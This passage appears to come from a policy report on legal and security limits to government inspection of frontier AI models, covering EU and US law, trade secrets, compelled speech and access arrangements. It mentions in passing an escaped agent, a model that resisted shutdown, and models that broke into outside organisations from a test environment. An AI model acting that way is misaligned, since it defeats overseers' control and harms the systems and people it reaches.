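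Meta appealed, and in February 2026 Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026), the Commission may use search terms that catch many irrelevant documents, and a request for information does not need the same safeguards as an inspection. The opinion does not bind the judges, but Courthouse News, in *Court adviser signals uphill climb for Meta in EU antitrust data fight* (2026), took it as a sign that Meta was unlikely to win tighter limits.

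The AI Office may have even more freedom to demand information than competition officials have. Competition officials investigate a suspected violation, so a court can check whether their questions relate to it. Article 91 of the AI Act does not require a suspected violation, and a great deal of information could help the AI Office assess compliance. A provider would probably do better to argue that the AI Office stated its purpose too vaguely than to argue that the information was useless.

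### Incriminating answers and lawyers' advice

Companies have no right to silence under the US Constitution, but EU law gives them a limited one. In Orkem (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but could not make a company admit that it had broken the law.

Orkem is a competition case, but the Court based its ruling on the general right to a defence, so the same rule probably applies under the AI Act. The AI Office could ask a developer when it first received an alert about an escaped agent and who read it, but not why the developer had failed to take adequate precautions, because any direct answer would admit the failure.

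The EU protects legal advice less than the US does. In Akzo Nobel (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that competition officials can read a company's messages with its in-house lawyers. EU law protects messages with outside lawyers if they concern the company's defence and the lawyer is qualified in the European Economic Area. US law normally protects confidential legal advice from in-house lawyers too. If the courts apply the competition rules to the AI Act, EU officials could read a Californian engineer's messages asking an in-house lawyer about a risky release, even if US officials could not.

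### Challenging an access decision

If the AI Office orders a provider to hand over a model's weights, the provider has two months and ten days to ask the General Court to annul the decision. It could argue that the AI Office failed to consult the AI Board, gave inadequate reasons, or could have learned the same things through an API. It could also repeat CCIA Europe's argument that the implementing regulation goes beyond Article 92. EU law lets a company raise that argument against a decision even when it is too late to challenge the regulation directly.

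Going to court does not suspend the decision. The provider must give access while the case continues, or risk a fine, unless the court grants interim relief. To get that relief, the provider must show that it has a plausible case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's.

Irreparable harm is usually the hardest to prove. Companies readily claim it, as Google did when it appealed an EU data-sharing order in September, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). A provider could argue that nobody can take back stolen weights, but it would have to show that a theft was likely. Showing that officials had seen something they should not have would not be enough. In 2004, at an earlier stage of the Akzo case, the President of the Court of Justice overturned an order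 that had kept disputed documents sealed. The President thought Akzo was sufficiently protected because the Commission would be unable to use the documents as evidence if Akzo won.

Facebook did get some interim relief. The General Court's president froze the demand in July 2020 while considering Facebook's application. In October the president refused a full suspension but paused the demand until the Commission had a procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Facebook's business. The Commission agreed to put these in a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present before deciding which to add to the file. A court might treat model weights similarly, allowing the tests but setting stricter conditions.

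The freeze lasted about three months. That is short for a competition case, but ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 showed that it is a long time for a frontier model. A provider could lose its application for interim relief and still delay the tests until the model was out of date.

### Two years of messages about safety

Imagine that a regulator orders a developer to hand over all internal messages about a model's safety from the past two years.

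In the US, the FTC might send this demand to find out whether the developer had lied to customers about safety. The FTC has authority over deceptive claims, and the messages could show what staff knew, so the demand would probably pass two parts of the Morton Salt test, authority and relevance. The developer's best objection is that "about safety" is too indefinite, since it could describe much of what its engineers write. The cost of searching is a weaker objection, because courts expect a company to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business.

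The developer would ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the FTC refused, the developer could wait for it to go to court, where a judge would probably enforce a version limited to certain employees and subjects. The developer could withhold its lawyers' advice. It would face no penalty for contempt unless it disobeyed the judge's order.

In the EU, the AI Office would have to say which of the developer's duties it was checking and specify the messages it wanted. A request for "all messages about safety" would be risky, so the office would do better to name some employees and supply search terms, as the Commission did with Facebook. The search would still return many irrelevant messages. For example, "shut down" would find messages about turning off a laptop as well as messages about a model that resisted being turned off.

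The developer would need to challenge each search term it objected to separately in its application to the court. It could not rely on Orkem to withhold a message in which an engineer wrote that the company was breaking the law, because the message already existed. It might also have to hand over advice from its in-house lawyers. It would normally have to comply before the court decided the case.

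A developer that received both orders should object formally before giving the AI Office any advice from its lawyers. US courts usually treat legal advice as still confidential if a company was forced to disclose it, but a company that hands it over without objecting may lose that protection in the American case as well.

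## The objections from trade secrets and compelled speech

Even if a government demand satisfies every rule on searches, a company in the US can object that forcing it to reveal a trade secret is an unconstitutional taking of its property, or that forcing it to write something it would rather not is compelled speech. These objections are mainly American. The EU's trade secrets directive expressly allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, so a provider there would mostly have to argue that a demand went further than necessary.

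### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists a model's weights, architecture, training data and system prompts as trade secrets, along with research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could qualify, if rivals would gain from knowing it.

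AI developers rely heavily on trade secrets because other kinds of intellectual property protect their work poorly. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI also comes from better data selection and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection if the company publishes it.

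Trade secret law covers only some of what a company would like to hide. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights cannot claim them as a trade secret. The law protects information that gives a company a competitive advantage, so a log showing that staff ignored an alert for two days does not qualify just because it would embarrass the company.

General descriptions rarely qualify as trade secrets either. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new way of filtering training data, which could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. Some general facts are still sensitive, though. Musser points out that anyone who knows how a developer collects its data can plant manipulated text for it to find, and so change how its future models behave.

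### The takings argument

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Companies argue that a trade secret is private property and that a law forcing them to disclose it destroys that property. They conclude that such a law is unconstitutional if it offers no payment.

The Supreme Court accepted the first premise in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell a product. Monsanto sued over a 1978 law that let the EPA publish some of the data and use one company's data to assess a rival's product.

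The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so the EPA would be taking Monsanto's property if it violated that guarantee. Before 1972, there was no such guarantee. After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew what the EPA might do with its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell. It could not reasonably have expected secrecy in either of those periods, so there was no taking.

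The Court did not strike down the law even for the middle period. It told Monsanto to seek compensation, first through the law's arbitration process and then, if necessary, in court. This greatly limits the argument against a federal inspection power, because a developer that won would normally get money and the inspection would still go ahead.

Tobacco companies won a trade secrets challenge to a Massachusetts law in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). The law required them to give the state the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish them if that might reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down because it offered no compensation. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

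The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought the law was automatically a taking because publishing a trade secret destroys all its value. The other used the more flexible test from Penn Central (1978), under which judges consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. That judge found the companies could expect secrecy because the law had traditionally allowed it, even though Massachusetts had never promised it.

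A more recent case had the opposite result. In 2018 Oregon began requiring drug makers to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases. The state normally publishes the reports, but it can publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and seven other states, ruled against it in August 2025, in an opinion that PhRMA (2026) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. By the end of 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them.

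The Ninth Circuit found that none of the Penn Central factors supported PhRMA, relying on the fact that drug makers work in a highly regulated industry. Elon Musk's AI company xAI objects to this reasoning in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), pointing out that pesticide makers did too and Monsanto still had a valid claim. This is a fair criticism, but Monsanto had a promise written into a statute. AI developers have no such promise for most of what they know and would have to rely on tradition, as the tobacco companies did, but their industry is too new to have much of one.

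A government can also argue that disclosure is a condition of entering the market. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), where it described Monsanto's licence to sell dangerous chemicals as a valuable government benefit but refused to treat selling raisins as one. AI developers currently need no licence, so their position is closer to that of the raisin growers. A licensing system would strengthen the government's argument, although Musser notes that some scholars think the government cannot demand property rights in exchange for a licence.

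### When only a regulator sees the material

A secret disclosed confidentially keeps most of its value, so the second premise is much weaker for that kind of disclosure. The AI Office's requests, Senator Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers all rely on confidential disclosure. Publication was the problem in Philip Morris, and Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve part of the public interest with less damage to companies.

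Officials can still leak a secret, by accident or on purpose. Journalists, competitors and others may also request it under freedom-of-information laws. The US law exempts confidential commercial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by holding that information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. EU institutions can refuse requests if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in it.

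A regulator might also use the material for another purpose or pass it to another agency. The EPA could take Monsanto's property without publishing its data, by using the data to approve a rival's product. Similarly, an agency that received a developer's weights for safety testing could run the model for its own intelligence work, or turn the developer's private test methods into an industry standard. EU law partly restricts such reuse. In Dow Benelux (1989), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could not use documents from a competition inspection for an unrelated purpose, but could open a new investigation because of what it had seen.

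Officials may also leave to work for a rival. Even if they take no documents, they may remember which training method failed. The law forbids them to use such secrets, but a company would struggle to prove that they had. xAI faced this difficulty when it accused OpenAI of getting its secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI has appealed, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports.

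### xAI v. Bonta

The main test of these arguments in AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The law is not an inspection power, because it gives officials no special access. But a ruling on what California can make developers publish would also affect what information officials can require from them.

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected it. The law covers systems released since the start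 of 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

xAI, which makes Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It made three claims:

- The law takes its trade secrets without compensation. xAI called it "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*.
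- The law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.
- The law is unconstitutionally vague, because companies cannot tell what it requires. LawAI, a research institute, confirms that the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be.

As evidence that it guards its data, xAI cited staff confidentiality agreements and storage systems that limit who can see the data and for how long. It also cited court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that allowed only the other side's lawyers to see training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In its complaint, xAI argued that customers care far more about how a model performs than about its datasets, the National Law Review reports.

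On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). The company had not shown that its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without giving away secrets. Bernal also found that xAI was unlikely to win its free speech or vagueness claims.

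xAI has a practical difficulty here, because it must describe a secret fairly precisely to prove that the law would expose it. But courts can receive such evidence under seal, and the orders xAI cited show that they know how to protect training data. The company could still build a better case.

xAI's best takings argument may be about older models. Jones Walker notes that developers who released a system before AB 2013 existed invested without knowing they would have to publish anything. They cannot now avoid the duty by staying out of California. Hattingh replies that a company entering a new industry in 2023, as xAI did, should have expected some regulation.

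xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. In its final written argument, in September, it said that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, supports the law. S.T.O.P. (2026) points out that xAI has already published a summary without apparent harm. That summary names only broad groups of data, such as public internet data, so it may show that xAI can comply cheaply or that it has disclosed too little. The state has not settled which.

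The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. Developers still have to publish their summaries while they wait for the ruling.

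### When an answer counts as speech

The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. How much protection they get depends on which of three tests a court applies.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for the government to pass. The law must serve a compelling interest and fit it closely, and most laws fail. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts normally use intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from Zauderer (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under Zauderer, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to a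 legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

xAI wants strict scrutiny for AB 2013. In its view, Zauderer only lets the government correct misleading advertisements, and commercial speech covers only offers to do business. A company that wants to say nothing about its training data is doing neither. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a victory on this point could endanger nearly any disclosure law, whereas a win on takings or vagueness would do less damage. At the other extreme, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) urged the court to use the Zauderer test, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about products.

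Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, following the Oregon drug case. There, the Ninth Circuit treated reports about a product's price and costs as commercial speech because they were closely connected to its sale. It noted that companies already have to explain executive pay to investors. Judge Carlos Bea dissented, arguing that a company's reasons for a price are a matter of opinion. A Ninth Circuit panel normally has to follow the court's earlier decisions, so xAI must either show that its case is different or hope the Supreme Court intervenes.

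The Ninth Circuit has been much less willing to let governments demand opinions from companies. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), it considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the law made companies take positions on political controversies, applied strict scrutiny, and found that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. California later agreed not to enforce them.

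A question about how many safety incidents a developer had in June is much closer to the drug law than to X Corp., because the developer could answer it with a number. But if officials ask whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, the developer has to make a judgement on a politically disputed subject. The developer would then have a better chance of persuading a court to apply strict scrutiny, even though a safety regulator might find that judgement more useful than the number.

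A November 2026 Ninth Circuit decision on California's climate laws fits this distinction. The court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which both involve much more estimation.

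The Supreme Court may soon change these rules. PhRMA has asked it to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for laws like Oregon's, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever expect their trade secrets to stay secret. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the US government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, hopes the Court will take the case and rule for the drug makers. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court hears 70–75% of the cases in which it makes such a request.

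### Confidentiality is a weaker answer to speech objections

Keeping a report confidential answers much of the takings argument, but a company may still have to write something against its will. California lost two cases even though it had promised confidentiality.

In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), charities challenged a California rule that required them to give the state the names of their largest donors. The state was supposed to keep the names secret, but the charities found nearly 2,000 confidential forms on the attorney general's website. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, partly because it could deter supporters, a concern the Court stressed again in the New Jersey subpoena case. The Court also found that California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud. The state could have asked particular charities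 for the names when it needed them.

The case concerned freedom of association, which a developer's test results do not obviously involve, since showing evaluation logs to a regulator is unlikely to deter a company's supporters. The Court's objection to collecting material in bulk and leaving it unused applies more easily to AI. A regulator that wants quarterly reports from every developer should be able to explain how it uses them.

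NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) is closer to AI safety. A California law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state argued that the assessments would stay confidential, but the Ninth Circuit said the First Amendment still applied. It used strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. A developer would surely cite this case against a law that made it write a confidential assessment of catastrophic risk. The government could answer that the California law, unlike a test for a model's dangerous capabilities, also pushed businesses to restrict what children could read.

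The speech objection is weakest when officials ask for documents that already exist or test the model themselves, since the company doesn't have to compose anything. Some US courts have treated source code as speech in cases about publishing it, so a developer might argue that handing over code or weights is compelled speech. That argument seems weak when only an inspector would see the material. Testing a model avoids most of the speech problem but again raises the question of whether officials are conducting a search.

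### The futures regulator that wanted source code

Companies can also defeat a demand for secrets without going to court. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a rule on automated trading called Regulation AT. It would have required trading firms to archive their source code and, as with ordinary business records, let CFTC or Justice Department staff inspect it on request without a subpoena.

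The firms objected that their business depended on the code. Someone who had it could copy a trading strategy or bet against it, and the firms doubted that the government could keep the code secure. The CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, so the dispute was about whether it should need a subpoena.

In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican commissioner, opposed this too, because a vote inside the agency would not give a firm the protections of a subpoena. Two months later he became acting chairman, and the proposal stalled. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2017 that would have required a subpoena, but it never became law. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and proposed broad principles for managing trading risks instead.

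No court decided whether Regulation AT was lawful, so it is not a legal precedent, and a change of government had a lot to do with its failure. But the episode shows that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to satisfy an industry whose most valuable asset is code. The drafters of an AI inspection law might face less opposition if they let a developer contest a demand before handing over its weights, even where the Constitution does not clearly require this.

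### What the safeguards cover

Governments can reassure companies about their secrets in several ways. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation also restricts who may see the file in a case against a provider.

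Article 78 is weaker on sharing and enforcement. It lets authorities exchange confidential information with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. It sets no penalty for an official who breaks the rules. A company could sue the EU for damages, as Stanley Adams did after the Commission failed to protect his identity as an informant against the drug maker Roche. The Court of Justice found the Commission partly liable in 1985. But a developer whose weights had leaked would find it hard to calculate the damage.

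Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. However, another law can authorise the disclosure, and the Act does not cover state officials. It also appears not to cover former federal employees or most outside contractors, so a law that used private inspectors would need its own secrecy rules. In Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the Act was not a promise of confidentiality to companies. A developer that wants such a promise should therefore look for it in the law that requires the disclosure.

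A viewing room protects secrets by keeping them on the company's premises. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it examine training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. An agency that used a similar arrangement would have no copy to leak, release under a freedom-of-information law or pass to another agency, though officials would still remember what they had seen. They might also find it hard to run long tests on a computer that the company controls, so a viewing room suits documents and source code better than thorough model evaluations.

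Letting companies redact documents if they give reasons mainly protects trade secrets from publication. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their published safety frameworks if they describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. Hattingh worries that companies will remove too much, because the definition of a trade secret is broad and nobody has to check their claims. A developer might remove an entire test procedure because a rival could copy it from a brief description. Hattingh proposes letting the state challenge redactions and forbidding them where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

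Legislators have to be careful about how much secrecy they promise. A firm promise makes companies more willing to cooperate, but under Monsanto it also gives them a property claim if the government later decides to publish the material. Musser suggests that laws should specify from the start when officials may publish, and create an arbitration process to set compensation if a company objects. A regulator that discovered an urgent danger in a developer's test results could then warn the public immediately and settle any compensation dispute afterwards.

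## The objection that inspection makes models less secure

Developers can argue that inspection is dangerous because thieves could steal a company's secrets from a regulator, even one that keeps its promises of secrecy. Stolen weights could be used to do serious harm, and every extra copy or connection gives thieves another chance to take them. Developers can add that regulators protect data less well than they do, and conclude that officials should get as little access as possible.

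The argument applies only to closed models. If a developer lets anyone download its weights, officials can download them too and no one needs to steal them. For closed models, each premise is at least partly true, but the evidence is more useful for deciding how officials should get access than for arguing that they shouldn't have it.

### What a thief would gain

A thief with a model's weights could strip out its safeguards, just as an examiner can, and the developer could not switch off the stolen copy or take it back. RAND, a US research institute, calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". The harm from a theft would depend on the model. Mythos, which can find and exploit security flaws, would be far more dangerous in a criminal's hands than a model that is only good at summarising emails.

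Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that this gets around the defences US companies have built to protect their weights. In September three US security agencies said six Chinese companies had done this to American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

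Keeping inspectors away from the weights would not prevent distillation. But distillation takes time and money and produces an imperfect copy, whereas someone who steals the weights has the model itself. The first premise holds for the most capable models, even if theft is only one way their abilities can spread.

### How much risk an inspector adds

Outsiders with permission to use a model have caused leaks before. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone then posted the whole model, including the weights, on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

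Mythos had a smaller leak. Fortune (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Using a model without permission is also much less serious than taking its weights.

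The risk depends on what outsiders are allowed to do. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported paper for RUSI drew on 39 experts, rated seven kinds of access. They judged the risk of theft to be high when an outsider can read the weights and medium when the outsider can only ask questions. They rated permission to change the model as the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could tamper with it. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates of theft, and they concern private evaluators, not regulators.

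An inspector's files can be dangerous even if they don't include the model itself. Hurel and colleagues rate the accidental exposure of evaluation results as a high risk, since a list of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. This part of the security argument applies to ordinary document requests as well as to deep access.

Inspection adds security risk, but how much depends on the kind of access officials get. A developer's engineers and contractors already use its models, so a few officials asking questions through an API add little risk. Putting a full copy of a model on a government computer adds much more, because a thief can then attack whichever copy is less protected.

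### Breaches at regulators and developers

The best recent evidence for the third premise is an email breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. The OCC discovered the breach in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports that the hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year.

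The OCC (2025) said the stolen emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* adds that they may also have included assessments of the banks' security weaknesses. The agency's acting head admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The OCC announced the incident that month, but many of the banks it supervises did not know about it until press reports appeared in April, according to S&P Global.

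JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citi made no such change because it had not been sending classified information by email, a source told Banking Dive. All three banks dealt with the same poorly secured regulator, but Citi had less at risk because of how it shared its secrets.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has had the same problem as the OCC. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the commission, and they may have traded on what they found. The agency detected the breach that year but did not discover the possible trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

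In March 2026 attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a cloud account behind the European Commission's public websites, and a criminal group published it online. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, says the Commission reported no effect on its internal systems. SecurityWeek notes that it was the second breach the Commission had confirmed that year. The breach of a website account is weak evidence of how the AI Office would protect model weights, but a provider that objects to handing over its weights would surely cite it.

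AI developers also have security weaknesses. RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five levels and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not a determined state. It also mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned about the company's technology.

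Regulators may not always be less secure than developers. The known breaches at agencies involved email, filings and websites, and an agency could guard model weights much more carefully than its email. A military agency may do this better than a young technology company. But regulators collect secrets from many companies, and better security wouldn't remove that disadvantage. If the AI Office held the weights of every leading model, an attacker would gain more by breaking into it than into any single developer.

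### What bank regulators changed

Even if all three premises were true, officials might only need to store less information, rather than see less of it. US bank regulators came to roughly this conclusion.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) tells banks to point out highly sensitive material, such as network diagrams and detailed results of security tests. Examiners will then consider reading it at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record. The agencies promise to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of confirming that it affects them, or sooner if they can. In their press release, the federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) stress that they will keep access to the information throughout an examination.

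The financial industry wants more than this. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, supports letting regulators read sensitive data on the bank's own systems but says that some material, including the results of simulated attacks, "should not be shared externally". This turns a security argument into an argument against supervision. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to withhold its most alarming test results, which a safety regulator most needs to see.

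### Four ways to give access

Officials can examine a model in at least four ways, and each has different risks.

| Arrangement | Main security risk | Main drawback for inspectors | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency receives a copy | A second target for thieves | They need costly computers and strong security | Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights; Senator Warner's bill would give weights to the NSA |
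| Inspectors work at the developer's premises | A visitor misuses what they see | The developer usually controls the equipment | OpenAI showed opposing lawyers training data this way; the FRONTIER Act would let developers require it for audits |
| Inspectors connect remotely | Someone steals an inspector's login | The developer can slow or restrict the connection | Common for testing closed models through an API |
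| Tests run in a sealed environment | Flaws in the hardware or software | They can run only agreed programs | Hurel and colleagues recommend it for access to weights |

A copy gives inspectors the most freedom. They can run any test as often as they like without the developer watching, and they can retrain the model without changing the version that customers use. But the developer has to trust the agency for as long as the copy exists. Keeping the copy on a computer with no internet connection would help protect it from hackers, but would do less to stop a dishonest official.

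On-site inspection keeps the weights on the developer's premises. It suits tests that require deep access but don't take months. A developer worried about tampering could provide a separate copy of the model on an isolated machine. Inspectors could ask to set up that machine themselves, so the developer doesn't control every part of the test.

The risk of remote access depends on what the inspector can reach. An account that only lets inspectors ask the model questions is fairly safe, while a remote connection to the servers that hold the weights might be riskier than a visit. Hurel and colleagues recommend strong identity checks and logins that expire automatically, because intruders can use forgotten accounts.

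A sealed environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the inspectors agree on a program that will run the test and on what results it may release.
2. The hardware produces a signed proof that this program, and no other, is running.
3. Both sides check the proof. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the inspectors send in their encrypted questions.
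4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

If the model is sealed inside a secure chip for testing, the developer never sees the questions and the inspectors never see the weights. This would answer most of the security objection, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that runs the test. Inspectors also need proof that the sealed model is the one customers use, since the developer could load a safer one. They cannot easily follow up on an unexpected result, because a new kind of test may require a new agreement.

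None of these arrangements removes the danger posed by the model being tested. The three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations all began in the test environment of Irregular, a private evaluator, according to Lowenstein Sandler. An agency that tests models with strong hacking abilities has to prevent them from breaking into outside systems as well as protect them from theft.

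### Whether developers can record the tests

Logs record who connects to a computer system and what they do there. Security teams want to see all of this activity, while inspectors want to keep their tests hidden. The European Commission can make a provider disable logging of the Commission's tests, but only as far as necessary to protect those tests.

Inspectors worry that a developer who sees the test questions could train the model to answer them well without making it any safer in general. Officials could not then reuse the test with much confidence. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks might also contain classified information. The Commission has to send the provider a formal decision before it tests a model, so it can't hide that it is testing, but it can try to hide what it asks.

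Developers worry that an intruder could use an inspector's login. If nobody was recording the session, the security team might not notice the intruder and could not work out afterwards what the intruder had seen. Anthropic presumably relied on logs when it said it had no evidence that the Mythos intruders got further than a supplier's systems. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators' sessions be logged and reviewed, and SIFMA wants banks' own software to record which documents examiners view. SIFMA's proposal is nearly the opposite of the Commission's rule, and it would show a bank what its examiners were interested in.

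One compromise is to record the connection without its content. The security team would see which account connected, when, and how much data it transferred out, but not the questions or the answers. The team would probably notice someone copying the weights, because the files are very large. It might miss an intruder who quietly used the model to plan a cyberattack.

A third party could fill that gap by holding the full logs. The developer could see them only after an alarm, or once the officials had finished using the questions. The third party would have to monitor the logs for intruders during the tests, because reviewing them a month later would be too late to stop a theft. It would also become another target for attackers, so it should hold as little data as possible and delete it on a fixed date.

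The agency could instead keep the logs itself and promise to report any breach quickly, as the US bank regulators now do. This is simpler, but the developer must trust the agency to notice a breach, and the OCC failed to notice one for more than a year. Testing on an isolated machine at the developer's premises may be safer, because an intruder would have far fewer ways to reach it and the developer would have less need to watch the content.

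The wording of the EU rule allows all of these. If a provider offered a workable compromise and the Commission still insisted on switching off every log, the provider could argue that the demand went further than necessary.

### When the inspector wants the model for itself

Besides theft by outsiders, a developer might fear that the agency itself will keep using the model after the inspection ends. This worry is greatest when an intelligence agency receives the weights, as the NSA would under Senator Warner's bill.

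The NSA helps protect American computer systems, and it also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. A model that finds security flaws is useful for both jobs. If the NSA's testers found that a model could exploit a flaw to break into a widely used operating system, the defensive side of the agency would want the flaw fixed, while the intelligence side might prefer to keep it secret.

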